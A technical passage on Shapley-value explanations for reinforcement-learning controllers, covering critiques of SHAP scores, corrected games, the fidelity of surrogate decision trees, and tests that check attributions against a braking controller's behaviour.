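In the far-and-fast state, speed gets a Shapley value of 0.15 although it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard this kind of result as a basic flaw. They call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant variable is never needed in a rule that guarantees the action, and it is never needed to change the action. If changing a group of variables can alter the action, changing only the relevant ones in that group can too, though they may need different new values. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant variable should therefore score zero.

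In the braking controller, distance at least keeps the larger value in the far-and-fast state. Other models can reverse the order, as in a small example from the same researchers' *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). A classifier has two binary inputs and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

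The state to explain is the last row. The class is 3 whenever $x_1$ is 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all four rows as equally likely and explain the class number. The average class number is 2.5 when neither variable is known, 3 when only $x_1$ is known, 3.5 when only $x_2$ is known, and 3 when both are known. Learning $x_1$ raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Learning $x_2$ raises the average by 1 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0.5, and with it all the credit, even though changing $x_2$ could not have changed the class.

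### How much depends on the class numbers

This example averages class labels as if they were quantities, which is the problem described earlier for action numbers. If we explain the probability of class 3 instead, the coalition values are 0.5 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 0.5 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as the critics would want.

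The critics made the same repair. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose that relabelling the classes should never change the scores, so they replace the class number with an indicator that is 1 when the class is the same as in the explained state and 0 otherwise. In their tests on six small trees with more than two classes, the SHAP package ranked an irrelevant variable above a relevant one in 43 of 112 states with class numbers and in none with the indicator. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes the indicator as a workaround for only some of the limitations.

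It is only a partial repair because the problem also occurs with yes-or-no outputs, where the indicator changes nothing important. One example comes from Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Its four binary inputs give an output of 1 in any of these cases:

- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1.
- $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 1.
- $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1 and $x_4$ is 0.

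Take the state in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. The output is 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_2$, $x_4$}. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values work out as follows:

| Variable | In a minimal sufficient set? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | yes | −0.125 |
| $x_2$ | yes | −0.333 |
| $x_3$ | no | 0.083 |
| $x_4$ | yes | 0 |

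The value for $x_4$ is zero because learning that $x_4$ is 1 makes the second case more likely and rules out the third, and these two effects happen to cancel. But $x_4$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the output, so an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the zero that $x_4$ played no part. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such misleading values exist for any number of variables above two or three. Their proof does not establish how often a trained controller would resemble one of these functions.

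### How often it happened in two published trees

Huang and Marques-Silva checked whether the problem arises outside constructed examples by examining two trees published by others. One diagnoses meningitis from nine variables, and the other, from a textbook, classifies fruit as ripe or unripe from six. For every possible combination of inputs, they tested whether some irrelevant variable had a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant one. This was true for 151 of 768 combinations (19.7%) in the meningitis tree and 82 of 486 (about 17%) in the fruit tree. In five decision diagrams, which are a more compact relative of trees, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

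Both trees have only two classes, so the numbering of classes cannot explain these results. The rates are still hard to apply to real use. They weight every combination of symptoms equally, although some combinations are much more common among patients than others. The count also includes reversals between values both close to zero.

But some of the reversals are large. For one combination in the meningitis tree, the patient's age was sufficient for the output together with either the absence of vomiting or the type of area the patient lived in. The absence of petechiae, which are small spots on the skin, was not in any minimal sufficient set. Yet its Shapley value was −0.143, more than three times the size of the values for vomiting and area, which were each 0.045.

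### Do the two notions answer the same question?

The main reply to the objection is that the two methods explain different things. A minimal sufficient set identifies the readings that fixed the action, while a Shapley value measures how much one reading made the action more or less likely than usual. This explains the values for petechiae and for speed in the far-and-fast state. In both cases, the reading usually counts against the output, but other readings overrode it.

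Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and reject it. They say they cannot see how to interpret the scores without misleading people, since a decisive variable can get zero and an irrelevant one can get the most credit. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who justified the method by saying that a variable with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

The criticism of that wording is fair, because most readers would take "no influence on the prediction" to mean that the variable could not have changed this prediction. Under that reading, the statement is false. The nullity axiom covers only variables that add nothing to any coalition, and speed adds something when the distance is unknown.

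The 0.15 for speed is still meaningful, because the controller does brake more often when the vehicle is fast and the distance could be anything. The value becomes misleading when someone uses it to decide which reading to change, or drops low-ranked variables from an explanation. For a tree, the engineer can guard against both mistakes by also finding the minimal sufficient sets. If a variable has a large value but appears in none of these sets, either other readings overrode it or it agreed with readings that had already determined the action. A variable that appears in one of the sets despite a value near zero may have effects that cancel.

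### Corrected scores and the dispute since 2025

Létoffé and colleagues went further than the indicator and defined a new game. A coalition is worth 1 if it is a sufficient set and 0 if it is not:

$$v_{\text{suff}}(C)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the known values in } C \text{ fix the action}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Shapley values of this game are the corrected scores. They are zero for irrelevant variables and positive for relevant ones. For the braking controller, they compare with the marginal values as follows:

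| State | Corrected: distance | Corrected: speed | Marginal, for braking: distance | Marginal, for braking: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| near, slow | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| far, fast | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| far, slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The corrected scores need no reference states, and they treat the two conditions of the AND equally, regardless of how often each occurs. But they lose all information about direction, so in the far-and-fast state they no longer show that high speed pushed towards braking.

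The corrected scores are also all-or-nothing. If the controller braked for a far obstacle at one rare speed, knowing the distance would no longer fix the action in the far-and-fast state, and half of the distance's score would shift to speed, although the controller's behaviour had hardly changed. The corrected scores may therefore suit checks for guarantees better than descriptions of typical behaviour.

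They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. This class includes decision trees, but the result does not imply that the task is NP-hard for trees alone. A surrogate tree with 15 variables has only 32,768 coalitions to check.

By January 2025, the critics no longer presented their results as a case against Shapley values as such. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the game that the SHAP package uses, which averages the model's output. They keep the Shapley formula, replace the game with the one based on sufficient sets, and offer a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the new scores. For models with numerical outputs, the user decides how close two outputs must be to count as the same. The authors still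 consider the existing scores, including those calculated from a single baseline, unfit for uses where rigour matters.

In September 2025, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* connected this work to the problem of trees that look different but make the same choices. The corrected scores depend only on the action in each possible state, so Tree 1 and Tree 2 get identical scores. The paper also improves on McTavish and colleagues' method for detecting such trees, which reduces each tree to a shortest logical formula. That reduction takes exponential time on some trees, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that the equivalence of two trees can be decided in polynomial time.

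Researchers still disagree about which game to use, much as in the argument between marginal and conditional values. Developers have kept building software on the older games. For example, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, published in 2026, computes path-dependent values from average outputs. An engineer who wants scores that respect sufficient sets has to choose them deliberately.

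## Checking whether the surrogate tree's values hold for the agent

Because TreeSHAP is fast, engineers often train a tree on the agent's choices, run TreeSHAP on the tree, and report the resulting values as the agent's reasons. The values are exact for the tree, but the agent may reach the same choices in a different way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs external fidelity and agreement on the reasoning behind them internal fidelity, and notes that external fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity.

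The shortcut can work well. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) applies it to AutoGluon, a forecasting system that combines many models, using an ensemble of trees as the surrogate. The researchers added a price variable with a known effect, and the surrogate's Shapley values for it had a correlation of 0.961 with that effect. This is good evidence for that variable, but it doesn't show that the values were the right size, since correlation ignores scale, or that the values for the other variables were right.

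### How the training data shape the tree

A surrogate tree depends on the states in its training data. The simplest source of these states is the agent's own rollouts. Laflamme and colleagues instead sampled their gear-shifting policy across the state space. VIPER starts with the agent's rollouts, then adds states that its own trees visit, and labels each state with the agent's action. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds with ten rollouts in each.

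DAGGER, the older algorithm on which VIPER builds, collects states in the same way but treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER weights them by what they cost. Let *V*(*s*) be the return the agent expects from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the return it expects if it first takes action *a*. The return that a copy loses compared with the agent is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))\big]$$

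where $\hat\pi$ is the copy's policy and the average runs over the states the copy visits. A mistake therefore costs the gap between *V* and the *Q*-value of the wrong action. VIPER doesn't know in advance which wrong action a tree will choose, so the stake by which it resamples states assumes the worst one:

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

This lets CART use its tests on states where mistakes lose a lot of reward. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while DAGGER needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

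The weighting also affects Shapley values, because path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the training counts stored in the tree. Suppose *w* is nine times as large in near-and-fast states as in the others. After resampling, near-and-fast states make up half of the training data, and CART still chooses Tree 1, which tests distance first. For the near-and-fast state, the path-dependent value for distance falls from 0.375 to 0.29 and the value for speed falls from 0.525 to 0.21, although the tree makes the same choices as before. The base value rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which is a warning sign because the controller brakes in only 10% of the states it visits. The interventional variant avoids this problem if the reference states come from the agent's log.

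When an agent trained with policy-gradient methods has no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the action probability as *Q*. With this substitute, *w* measures how firmly the agent rejects its least likely action, which may have little to do with how serious a mistake would be. For the earlier controller that brakes with 88% probability when near and fast, *w* is about 2 in near-and-fast states, 4 in far-and-fast states and 7 in the two slow states. Resampling would reduce the share of near-and-fast states from 10% to about 4%, even though a wrong action there could cause a crash.

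### A perfect copy that reads the wrong sensor

Consider again the vehicle with two distance sensors that always agree. The agent reads only the first sensor. For CART, both sensors separate the actions equally well, so it has no basis for preferring either. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the random seed decides which one the tree tests. If the tree tests the second sensor, it still makes the agent's choice in every visited state, so its fidelity is 100%. The values for the near-and-fast state are:

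| | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tree, marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.533 |

The tree's marginal values for the two sensors are the reverse of the agent's. An engineer who relied on the tree's values would conclude that the vehicle can brake without its first sensor, which is the only one the agent uses.

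Real sensors occasionally disagree, and a single logged disagreement at high speed is enough to make CART favour the sensor the agent reads. But if the sensors disagree in one visit in a thousand, a log of 500 independent states has about a 60% chance of containing no disagreements.

### What fidelity guarantees

Linearity makes it possible to calculate how far the tree's values can be from the agent's. Let *f* be the tree's probability of braking, π the agent's, and *d* = *f* − π the difference. Both the marginal and the conditional rule average a model's output, so the coalition values for *d* are the tree's minus the agent's. It follows that

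$$\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(\pi)=\phi_i(d)$$

The error in each Shapley value is therefore itself the Shapley value of the difference between the two models.

Suppose both models always take the same action in a given state. Then *d* is 0 where they agree on braking and 1 or −1 where they do not. Let δ be the disagreement rate, or 1 minus the fidelity, measured on the states the agent visits. The limit on the conditional values follows in three steps:

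1. For a coalition *C*, the conditional rule averages *d* over the visited states that match the known values. The size of this average is at most the share of those states in which the models disagree.
2. Averaged over all the states the agent visits, that share is at most δ, whatever the coalition.
3. Each gain in the Shapley formula is the difference between two coalition values, so its average size is at most 2δ. The Shapley value is an average of such gains, so the same limit applies:

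$$\mathbb{E}_s\big|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(\pi)\big|\le 2\delta$$

At a fidelity of 95%, the average error per variable is thus at most 0.10. This limit is hard to improve, because with a single state variable, a tree that brakes wrongly in 5% of visits and is otherwise correct has an average error of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. For Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers, whose trees have a fidelity of 97.9%, the limit is 0.042, which is small enough to be useful.

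The limit applies to the average error over visits, so errors in rare states can be much larger. The one-leaf tree that never brakes has a fidelity of 90%, so its limit is 0.2. All its Shapley values are zero, and its average errors are 0.14 for distance and 0.125 for speed. In the near-and-fast state, however, the errors are 0.475 and 0.425, which equal the agent's conditional values.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a similar pattern in surrogates that approximate a model around one input. The mean squared difference between surrogate and model was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the input being explained. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still miss much of what makes them accurate. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance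 in a neural network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, against 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data.

If the agent acts partly at random, δ has to be the average difference between the two models' probabilities. In the earlier example of a leaf where the agent brakes 55% of the time and the tree outputs 100%, *d* is 0.45.

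### Why the guarantee does not cover TreeSHAP

The limit applies to conditional values, but interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal values. The sensor example shows that these can be off by 0.5 even when the tree and the agent agree on every visited state. The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP can give different results for two trees with identical outputs.

The derivation fails for marginal values because the marginal rule evaluates both models on hybrid states, where nobody has measured their agreement. To repair it, let $\delta_C$ be the disagreement rate on hybrids that take the variables in *C* from one visited state and the rest from another, drawn independently. The same steps then give

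$$\mathbb{E}_s\big|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(\pi)\big|\le \mathbb{E}_C\big[\delta_C+\delta_{C\cup\{i\}}\big]$$

where *C* is the set of variables that arrive before *i* in a random order.

In the sensor example, the two models disagree when a hybrid takes its sensor readings from different states, the readings differ and the vehicle is fast. When the sensors come from different states, one of them shares its state with the speed. That state is near-and-fast in 10% of cases, and the other sensor then reads far with probability 0.6. It is far-and-fast in 40% of cases, and the other sensor then reads near with probability 0.4. The disagreement rate for these hybrids is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. Hybrids that take both sensor readings from the same state produce no disagreement. Adding the first sensor to a coalition always changes whether the two readings come from the same state, so one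 of the two terms in the formula is 0.22 and the other is 0. The limit and the actual average error for the first sensor are both 0.22.

If all the state variables were independent, hybrids would have the same distribution as visited states, so ordinary fidelity would limit the marginal errors too. Treating the two sensors as one player also solves the problem here, because their readings then always match.

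The guarantee for conditional values is of limited help. These values depend only on what the agent does in visited states, so an engineer with enough matching states in the log can calculate them without a tree. They also can't show which of two sensors with matching readings the agent uses.

### SILVER and ReShap

Some researchers use the agent's Shapley values to build the surrogate itself. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, propose a method called SILVER for tasks with two actions:

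1. Run the trained agent and calculate the Shapley values of its action in each visited state. Each state now has a list of values, one per variable.
2. Group these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means.
3. Find boundary points halfway between cluster centres, and look up the states that correspond to them.
4. Fit a linear formula to those states, and choose the action according to its sign.

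The clusters have a sound basis when there are two actions. In the braking example, the efficiency axiom makes the values add up to 0.9 in every state where the controller brakes and −0.1 in every other state.

Li and colleagues tested the formulas on two standard control problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the formulas for all three agents earned the maximum reward of 500 in ten test episodes. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, two formulas earned more reward than the agents they came from and one earned slightly less. These rewards do not establish that the formulas use the variables as the agents do, and the two formulas that beat their agents clearly behave differently from them.

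With more actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so its position no longer identifies the action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* therefore queries the agent for its action at every boundary state. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of clusters and so only 36 boundary points for training the surrogate.

*ReShap*, the successor to that paper, abandons boundary points and trains on every state from 1,000 episodes. It covers Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner and a moon lander. For the two Atari games, a neural network first reduces the screen images to 16 numbers, which serve as the state variables. The researchers trained agents with three algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and copied each into a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The surrogates earned these percentages of their agents' returns:

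| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Moon lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Moon lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Moon lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

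Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, but these numbers have no meaningful order. The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because they always repeated one action, which leaves almost nothing to attribute. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree is a single leaf for all 173,506 logged states, so its perfect fidelity doesn't test whether values carry over from a tree to an agent.

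The moon lander's DQN agent is a better test. The tree agreed with it on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression on 73.0%. The tree earned less than half the agent's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return. At 78.0% fidelity, the upper bound on the average error of the tree's conditional values is 0.44, which is too loose to support any claim about the agent.

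*ReShap* computes its Shapley values on the agent, which avoids the shortcut. It then uses them to help explain the surrogates, which assumes that the agent's values also hold for the surrogates. The moon lander results are at least consistent with this assumption, since vertical speed has the largest average Shapley value for all three agents and is also the first variable that the PPO agent's tree tests. But *ReShap* does not calculate Shapley values for the trees and compare them with the agents' values.

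The human study in *ReShap* measures whether people can follow the surrogate tree. Fifty participants received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would take. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. People might follow the tree perfectly even if it used different variables from the agent, so the study doesn't test whether the tree's values hold for the agent.

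The study also seems to have used an older tree. Its questions give values for variables 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. The example path in the October 2025 paper tests the same three variables, with cutoffs between about 2,300 and 14,200. The corresponding path in *ReShap* tests variables 13, 7 and 11, with cutoffs of about 20 or less. The participants' answers therefore probably don't apply to the tree whose returns *ReShap* reports.

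### Do models with similar predictions share attributions?

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect occurs when many models perform about equally well but work differently. *Can we Agree?* (2023) applies the term to pairs of models that make similar predictions but rank the variables differently. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and ranked each model's variables by average Shapley value. In one case, a variable ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another, although the models were almost equally accurate. This extreme case does not show how much disagreement is typical.

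Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured typical disagreement on 24 datasets. The main experiment trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, kept the test cases on which all five predicted the same class, and compared their Shapley rankings in pairs. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. A further experiment added neural networks:

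| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Tree-based models thus largely agree with each other, but a ranking that several trees share may not hold for the neural network the surrogate is meant to represent. Almost half of the comparisons between networks and tree-based models fell below 0.5, partly because the networks often disagree among themselves.

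Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause, and points to a test in which two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. That test is weak because XGBoost does no random sampling at its default settings, so the two seeds probably produced the same model.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a good surrogate. The models compared were trained separately on the data and had to agree only on the class, whereas a surrogate is trained on the agent's own choices. A surrogate that matched the agent on every possible input, including hybrids, would have the same marginal values. The forecasting study's correlation of 0.961 is consistent with this, since its surrogate was trained on the output of the system it explained.

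### Comparing the tree with the agent directly

The most direct check is to calculate Shapley values on the agent for a sample of states and compare them with the tree's. Both calculations must use the same output, removal rule and reference states, or the values could differ for reasons other than the tree's errors in copying the agent. With 20 variables, sampling 10,000 orders for each of 200 states takes about 40 million runs of the policy, or 40 seconds at a million runs per second. For larger samples, the engineer could train FastSVERL, Beechey and Şimşek's method, if the comparison uses conditional values.

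The sample should include rare but important states as well as typical ones. If the top variable matches in all 100 randomly chosen states, the mismatch rate over all visits is probably below 3%. This result is weak evidence about near-and-fast states if they make up only 1% of visits, so the engineer should sample them separately.

The result also depends on how the engineer measures agreement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a common measure for surrogates, the average overlap between the two models' top *k* variables. In the sensor example, this overlap is 0% for *k* = 1, 50% for *k* = 2 and 100% for *k* = 3, while Spearman's correlation is −1, the lowest possible. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that the choice of measure matters when comparing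 explanations across models. Reporting the average difference for each variable avoids choosing a *k* and shows which variables are wrong.

A second check is to train several trees with different random seeds and different samples of the log, and compare their rankings. If each tree is equally likely to use either distance sensor, ten trees will all use the same one about 0.2% of the time. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to check surrogates of engineering simulators, and treats differing explanations as a reason to collect more data.

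Thackshanaramana scores each case by the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The fifth model came from the same small group of model types, so a high score does not show that a neural network would agree. Disagreement between the trees is more informative, because at most one of two conflicting rankings can match the agent's.

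The engineer can also leave one variable out and retrain the tree. In the sensor example, the tree's fidelity stays at 100% without the first sensor, so the engineer can't tell from the log which sensor the agent reads, even if every tree happened to use the same one.

### Measuring agreement on hybrid states

For marginal values, the engineer should also measure fidelity on the hybrids that the calculation uses. To build a hybrid, the engineer draws two visited states and a random order of the variables, then takes the first few variables in that order from one state and the rest from the other. The engineer then runs both models on the hybrid. Nobody needs to drive the vehicle into these states, because the agent's network accepts any input. In the sensor example, fidelity is 100% on visited states but 78% on hybrids that separate the two sensors. Grouping the results by which variables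 were separated shows where the models differ.

If agreement on hybrids is poor, the engineer can label some hybrids with the agent's actions and add them to the training data. CART is then more likely to choose the first sensor, since only that sensor predicts the agent's action when the two readings conflict. But a tree of limited size may use some of its tests on impossible states and lose fidelity on real ones, so the engineer has to measure fidelity on both.

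Random noise is a poor substitute for hybrids. Burger added noise to census records and found that about 73% of the results broke physical limits, for example with a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between variables did not help. A hybrid can also be impossible as a whole, but each of its readings comes from the log. Burger also found that the choice of sampling method changed the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well they predicted the model's output. A good fit was therefore not enough to determine which coefficients were right.

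### Using a tree to estimate the agent's own values

A tree can also help without replacing the agent. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much different groups of training images contributed to an image generator. It calculates *v*(*C*) for a sample of coalitions, trains an ensemble of trees to predict *v*(*C*) from a list of zeros and ones recording which groups are in the coalition, and runs interventional TreeSHAP on the ensemble.

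The same method could explain a controller. For the near-and-fast state, the training data would be the agent's four coalition values: 0.1 with nothing known, 0.5 with only distance, 0.4 with only speed and 1 with both. TreeSHAP with the empty coalition as its baseline then returns 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed. With two distance sensors, knowing the second one never changes the agent's marginal coalition values, so a tree that fits them exactly gives that sensor a Shapley value of zero.

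The remaining error comes from the trees' mistakes in predicting coalitions outside the sample. An engineer can reduce it by sampling these mistakes and correcting for them, as RegressionMSR does. But every explained state needs its own coalition values and trees, so this method loses the main benefit of a surrogate policy, that one tree can explain millions of states.

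## Testing the values against the controller's behaviour

An engineer cannot conclude from a Shapley value near zero that a sensor is unnecessary, or from a large value for speed that the vehicle would not have braked at a lower speed. Even accurate Shapley values do not establish such conclusions, because they average over many combinations of known and unknown variables. The engineer can check these conclusions by running the controller again with different inputs.

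### Changing a reading

The simplest test is to change one reading, run the policy again and see whether the action changes. In the near-and-fast state, lowering the speed from 25 metres per second to 5 stops the braking controller from braking. In the far-and-fast state, the same change does not alter the action, although speed has a Shapley value of 0.15 there. This test needs no reference states or removal rule, and its result directly describes the policy's behaviour in that state.

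A small change to an input may not reveal that the controller depends on it. If the controller counts anything above 12 metres per second as fast, lowering the speed from 25 to 15 will not change its choice. The engineer should therefore try several values across the range the vehicle can reach.

Some readings also have to change together. If the controller observes the time to collision, the engineer must adjust that reading whenever the distance changes, or the input will be physically impossible. When testing for sensor faults, however, the engineer should change only the faulty reading, because a real fault can produce this kind of mismatch.

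Testing variables one at a time can miss the influence of those that back each other up. An example is the controller that brakes if the vehicle is fast and either of two distance sensors reads "near". When it is braking and both sensors read "near", changing one to "far" has no effect, but changing both stops the braking. Testing every pair as well as every single variable would reveal this, and 20 variables form only 190 pairs.

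### Hiding a variable

An engineer who wants to know how much a variable matters overall can hide it in every state, usually by replacing its reading with the average. For the braking controller, the averages are 40 metres and 15 metres per second. The share of visits in which the action changes depends heavily on the replacement:

| Replacement | Distance hidden | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| average, "fast" begins at 12 | 10% | 30% |
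| average, "fast" begins at 20 | 10% | 10% |
| random reading from the log, either cutoff | 22% | 20% |

The cutoff matters here only because the vehicle never travels at the average speed of 15. Using random readings avoids this problem and gives 22% and 20%, which equal the average absolute Shapley values of the two variables. The percentages and Shapley values match for any visit frequencies when a controller needs two conditions to act, but not for controllers in general.

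The number of changed actions also does not measure how much harm they do. With the lower cutoff, hiding the speed makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily in 30% of visits. Hiding the distance changes only 10% of the actions, but the vehicle then never brakes for an obstacle. To measure the harm, the engineer has to let the controller drive with the variable hidden and compare the return. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common test of explanations, along with the reverse test, in which hiding the variables ranked as unimportant should make little difference.

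A lower return shows that this controller does worse with this replacement, but not that the task requires the variable. The network may respond badly to combinations of values that were absent from its training.

Scores based on masking can also be uninformative for a very confident model. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces the top variables with their averages and computes 1 minus the relative change in output. If the model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, masking even important variables barely changes them, and the score stays near 1. The paper describes a score near 1 as a sign that the masking had a noticeable effect, but under its formula such a score means the output barely changed.

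### Retraining without a variable

A third option is to train a new controller that never sees the variable, which avoids giving a controller inputs unlike those it was trained on. However, retraining shows whether the task requires the variable rather than whether the original controller relies on it. If the vehicle has two distance sensors that always give the same reading, a controller trained without the first sensor will do just as well, even if the existing controller would crash without it.

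Retraining can also fail for reasons unrelated to the variable. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the variables of two standard tasks with a decision tree and, separately, with a gradient-based method, then retrained agents without the lowest-ranked variables. In CartPole, the gradient method ranked the pole's angle last. Without the angle, agents trained with PPO still solved the task almost every time, while agents trained with DQN never learned to. The DQN result alone would have suggested that the task requires the angle.

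The tree ranked the cart's position last, and agents without it did as well as agents with all four variables. In the moon-landing task, the gradient method's ranking was generally better for choosing which variables to remove. Across both tasks, agents solved 45% of episodes when Stieger removed variables by the tree's ranking, 58% when the gradient ranking was used and 68% when the two were combined.

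### Do important variables affect the return?

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether variables with large Shapley values are also the ones an agent needs to earn its reward. They used the same six simulated tasks as in their study of reference-set size. The actions in these tasks have several parts, such as the torque at each joint, so they defined the importance of variable *j* as

$$FI_j=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{\text{mean of }|\phi_{j,a}|}{\sigma_a}$$

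where *A* is the number of parts and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of part *a*. They then replaced one variable at a time with its average, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the return. If important variables matter for reward, the correlation between importance and remaining return should be strongly negative:

| Task | State variables | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
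|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

Importance predicted how much hiding a variable would hurt the controller's performance well in the two simplest tasks, but only roughly in three others. In those three, hiding a variable with low importance sometimes hurt performance more than hiding one with high importance. Part of the agreement may arise because both KernelSHAP and the hiding test replace readings with values that may not fit the rest of the state.

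Importance was useless for the hopper, a one-legged robot, because hiding any variable ruined its performance. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore trained new hopper agents, each without one of the 11 variables. Most earned about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all the variables. The exceptions were the agents without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. The original agent thus depended on every variable, although most were not individually necessary for the task.

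Recordings of the episodes show that when hiding a low-importance variable caused a large loss, the robot had fallen over or reached a state that ended the episode. The mismatches may occur because the importance score measures how far a variable moves the torques, but even a small torque error can topple an unstable robot. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that interactions between variables also contribute, and leave the cause for future research.

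Two further results matter when removing sensors. Hiding several variables together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one separately did little harm. When the swimmer could not observe the angle of its front tip, it either swam very well or stopped moving, depending on whether its actions suited the side the tip was on. The average return describes neither outcome, so the engineer should also look at individual episodes.

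### Sudden jumps over time

Engelhardt and colleagues also plotted the swimmer's Shapley values over an episode. For one of its two motors, the sideways velocity of the front tip had a large positive Shapley value until about the tenth time step and a large negative one afterwards. Shapley values add up to the difference between the current action and the average action, so when the action switches from one extreme to the other, the values must switch too. The tip's velocity contributed strongly in the direction of the action throughout, so the change of sign doesn't mean that its role changed.

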